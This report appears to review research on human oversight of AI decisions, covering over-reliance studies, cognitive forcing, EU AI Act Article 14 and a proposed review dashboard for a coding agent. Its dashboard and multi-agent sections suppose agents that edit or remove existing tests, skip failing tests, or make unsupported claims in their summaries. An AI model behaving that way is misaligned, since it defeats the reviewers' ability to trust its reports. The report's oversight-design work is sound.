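| People decide every case | One of three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | No prediction for individual cases | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | The AI's probability | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Showing its prediction on the uncertain cases raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which was not significant, so the recommendation to disclose it there matters little in practice. When people had to decide every case, showing it raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Showing the prediction is therefore easier to justify on a dashboard where reviewers must see cases the AI is confident about.

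### Why the two studies seem to disagree

| | Jain and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge sentences from a chatbot's answers | Judge statements written from Wikipedia |
| AI | A fact-checker with web search, 87.7% accurate | GPT-4o without web search, 73.3% accurate |
| Participants | Online, about 72 per display in the main comparison | Online, roughly representative of US adults |
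| What the AI disclosed | Combinations of search results, evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | A probability |
| Correct answer shown after each case | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Main problem | People followed wrong verdicts | People gave their own judgement too much weight |

Over-reliance on an AI and under-response to it can occur together, partly because researchers define them differently. Suppose the AI gives each of 100 statements a 90% chance of being true, and 90 of them are true. Someone who always agrees with the AI will get those 90 right but miss all 10 false ones, probably more than they would miss without the AI. Jain and colleagues would count this as over-reliance. But someone who rejects the AI's prediction more often and gets only 85 right has, by Agarwal and colleagues' standard, responded too little to it.

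Agarwal and colleagues attribute the weak response mainly to overconfidence. When participants said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. In the researchers' model, correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1 points. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true.

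The form of disclosure probably explains some of the remaining difference. Jain and colleagues' most harmful displays combined a verdict with reasons for it, whereas a bare "57% likely to be true" gives no reasons. Agarwal and colleagues' method assumes that only the probability matters, not the wording or anything else on the screen, so it cannot show whether evidence or a written explanation would help. A direct test would give all participants evidence on the uncertain cases and show the AI's probability to only half of the participants.

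Human review may add little when the AI is more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues used their curve to predict results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model that, with web search, was right on 86.4% of statements. If people saw its predictions but decided every case, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best policy would send people 13.9% of cases and reach 86.7%. That 0.3-point gain is doubtful, because 12 of the 20 apparent AI errors that the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels. The forecast also assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

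### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they see or accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 online participants. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time and gave reasons for its suggested replacements.

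Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately, with or without a confidence score when the AI was uncertain. Adding the score made no significant difference. Other participants used one of three forcing designs:

- They clicked a button to see the advice.
- They made their own decision first and could then change it.
- They waited 30 seconds for the advice.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
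|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rating of system complexity (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse in those cases than people without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. The published averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which almost cancelled the gain when it was wrong. With a more accurate AI, forcing could lower average accuracy, though a team might accept this if missed errors are especially harmful.

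The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, but a 30-second wait adds 50 minutes to every 100 cases, while a button adds almost no time. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice, but not significantly more mentally demanding. The more people liked or trusted the system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong, so user ratings alone could lead a designer to choose the wrong display.

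Buçinca and colleagues also report that people with a high need for cognition benefited more from cognitive forcing. This holds for the strictest measure, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who got both right from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant increase. For the ingredient alone, both groups improved significantly and by similar amounts.

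### Questions about an AI's plan

People who review an AI agent's work often see its plan first. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking reviewers questions about the plan would help them find errors. In their online experiment, 214 people each reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group answered a question about what the AI had assumed in a step of its plan. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

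According to the abstract, the assumptions question reduced over-reliance most effectively. The group that answered it had the lowest rate of over-reliance, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the what-if group. The difference from the group with no questions was not significant, so the experiment is weak evidence that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing.

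The follow-up analysis makes the result harder to interpret. Ghosh and colleagues' model, which accounted for differences between people and tasks, reversed both the order of the four groups and the difference between tasks with and without errors. In this model, people who answered the assumptions question had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback compared with people who answered no question (odds ratio 0.45). Accidentally coding accurate answers as inaccurate would explain both reversals, but the paper does not address this possibility.

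Asking both questions was not significantly better than asking either one, although participants rated the pair as the most helpful. The assumptions question alone was also less mentally demanding than the pair. A designer who wants to try asking about the plan should therefore start with one question.

### Design choices and the evidence for them

In the next table, "tested" means an experiment compared the choice with an alternative and measured people's decisions. "Extrapolated" means the support comes from a different task or a similar design. "Conjectural" means there is an argument for the choice but no direct test.

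| Design choice | Status | Main reason or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Let the AI decide confident cases | Tested in fact-checking | The AI's confidence was useless for finding errors in possibly deceptive conversations |
| Show checkable evidence by default | Tested in fact-checking | The benefit was small and disappeared among practised participants |
| Withhold the verdict until the reviewer has judged | Tested with lay people | People caught more AI errors but were no more accurate overall |
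| Show confidence in three levels instead of an exact figure | Tested in fact-checking | Accuracy was almost identical |
| Open written explanations and full logs on request | Extrapolated | Buçinca and colleagues put all the advice behind a button, not individual explanation types |
| Put evidence before the AI's reasoning | Conjectural | The reviewer can form a view before reading an argument for the verdict |
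| Keep warnings about irreversible actions visible | Conjectural | A delayed warning could come too late |
| Remove aids as reviewers gain skill | Conjectural | Practised fact-checkers no longer gained from evidence, but nobody tested a display that changes with skill |

Automating decisions by confidence alone also treats all mistakes as equally serious. Suppose an AI is 97% sure about each of two decisions, and a half-hour review catches half of its errors. On average, a review saves less than a minute of repair time if a mistake would take one hour to fix (3% × 50% × 1 hour), but 7.5 hours if it would take 500. When a mistake would take that long to repair, a person should review the decision even if the AI is very confident.

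### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes some systems used to identify people by their faces or other physical features. The European Commission's *Article 14* page contains the current text. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

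- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop

For some systems that identify people remotely, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in areas such as law enforcement.

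These requirements do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product laws listed in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly after it. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

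Article 14 of the AI Act does not prescribe a screen layout or set a maximum rate of over-reliance. A training slide about automation bias could make reviewers aware of it without changing their decisions. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A deployer still has to measure oversight to know whether it works.

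### Can reviewers reconstruct what happened?

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written at Gradient Institute for the Australian government, recommends ways to measure it. The framework covers systems in which several AI agents pass work to one another, so the reasons for a result may be spread across several agents' records. A reviewer could understand each record and still not know how the agents reached the result.

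One recommendation is to periodically sample completed work and ask reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, what evidence the agents used, and where a person could have intervened. The organisation then measures how accurate the reconstruction is, how long it takes, which handoffs between agents the reviewer missed, and how confident the reviewer is. For example, if one agent wrote code, another tested it and a third summarised the results, the reviewer might have to work out which agent had skipped a failing test.

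People in the income and apartment experiments who understood a model better were no better at catching its mistakes, so reconstruction is not enough by itself. Reid and colleagues also recommend inserting known failures into the approval queue to see whether reviewers catch them. For past cases, they would compare the errors reviewers find when given enough time with the errors reviewers find under a normal workload. A large gap would suggest that reviewers need more time or fewer cases, since the display and the errors are the same in both conditions.

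Other recommendations include a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds this limit, the organisation should slow the process, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Another recommendation is to reserve some decisions for people so that reviewers keep their skills. These recommendations do not come from trials.

### Reviewing a coding agent's change

The following dashboard for a coding agent is an extrapolation, since no study has tested this layout. Suppose an online shop asks the agent to add code that retries failed card payments. The agent changes four files, and every test passes. But if the bank takes the money and its reply gets lost, the new code will charge the customer again.

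The first screen contains only what the reviewer needs to form a view:

- the request in its original words
- the changed lines of code
- the test results, with separate lists for tests that already existed and tests that the agent wrote or edited
- any warning about an irreversible action
- a button to stop the agent

The reviewer chooses "accept", "reject" or "unsure" and names one assumption behind the change. Here a careful reviewer might write, "No reply means the payment failed." Writing this down may be enough to reveal the fault.

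The second screen then adds the agent's summary, departures from the plan, and alerts from a separate monitoring system. Each claim in the summary links to an entry in the log. If the agent claims that it tested lost replies, the link should lead to that test. The screen marks any claim without a matching entry as unsupported. The reviewer can also open the full log. The reviewer then confirms or changes the decision, and the system saves both versions.

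A second person must review the change before it takes effect if any of these conditions applies:

- It affects payments, logins, personal data or the deletion of files.
- The agent edited or removed an existing test.
- The reviewer is still unsure, or changed from "reject" to "accept" after seeing the second screen.
- An alert remains unresolved.

The payment change would meet the first condition even if the first reviewer accepted it. The second reviewer should start from the first screen without seeing the first reviewer's decision. Minor changes that engineers can easily undo may need only automated checks and occasional sampling. The agent's confidence should not exempt a change from review, because that confidence is not independent evidence.

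To test whether the two screens help, the company could compare them with a single screen showing the same information. It would randomly assign reviewers to the layouts and give each reviewer 20 faulty and 20 sound changes from a larger pool of past work. It would mainly measure the share of faulty changes caught, the share of sound changes accepted, and the time per change. If reviewers catch 50% of faults with the single screen and the company wants to detect a rise to 60% with two, it needs about 38 reviewers per layout, assuming the same power and similarity between one person's judgements as in the earlier calculations.

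The company should also decide in advance how much extra review time it will accept for each additional fault caught. Suppose 5 in 100 real changes are faulty, and the two screens raise the catch rate by 10 percentage points but add two minutes to each review. Reviewers would then catch one extra fault for every 200 changes and spend nearly seven more hours reviewing them. That may be worthwhile for faults that charge customers twice, but not for misplaced buttons.

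This trial would show which layout works better but not why. The first judgement, the question about assumptions and the delayed summary could each be responsible. If the two-screen layout works better, the company could then compare four groups of reviewers: one with only the first judgement, one with only the question, one with both and one with neither.

### Keeping a full record behind a simple screen

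Withholding information from reviewers may seem to weaken accountability. If an accepted change causes harm, the organisation has to explain what the agent did and why a person approved it. A reviewer could also fairly object to being blamed for something the screen did not show.

The organisation can meet much of this objection by storing more than it displays by default. Reid and colleagues recommend logging each agent's actions, handoffs, intermediate outputs and relevant context. For a staged dashboard, the organisation should also log what appeared on each screen, what the reviewer opened, and both of the reviewer's decisions. An investigator could then tell whether the reviewer overlooked a warning or was never shown it. Even if the dashboard showed everything at once, the investigator would still need a record of how the reviewer used it.

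Reviewers should be able to open the full record before their final decision, and have enough time and authority to act on what they find. A record available only afterward can help investigators, but it comes too late for the reviewer. If investigators repeatedly find that the decisive fact was in a panel few reviewers opened, the designer should move that information to the first screen and test the new layout.
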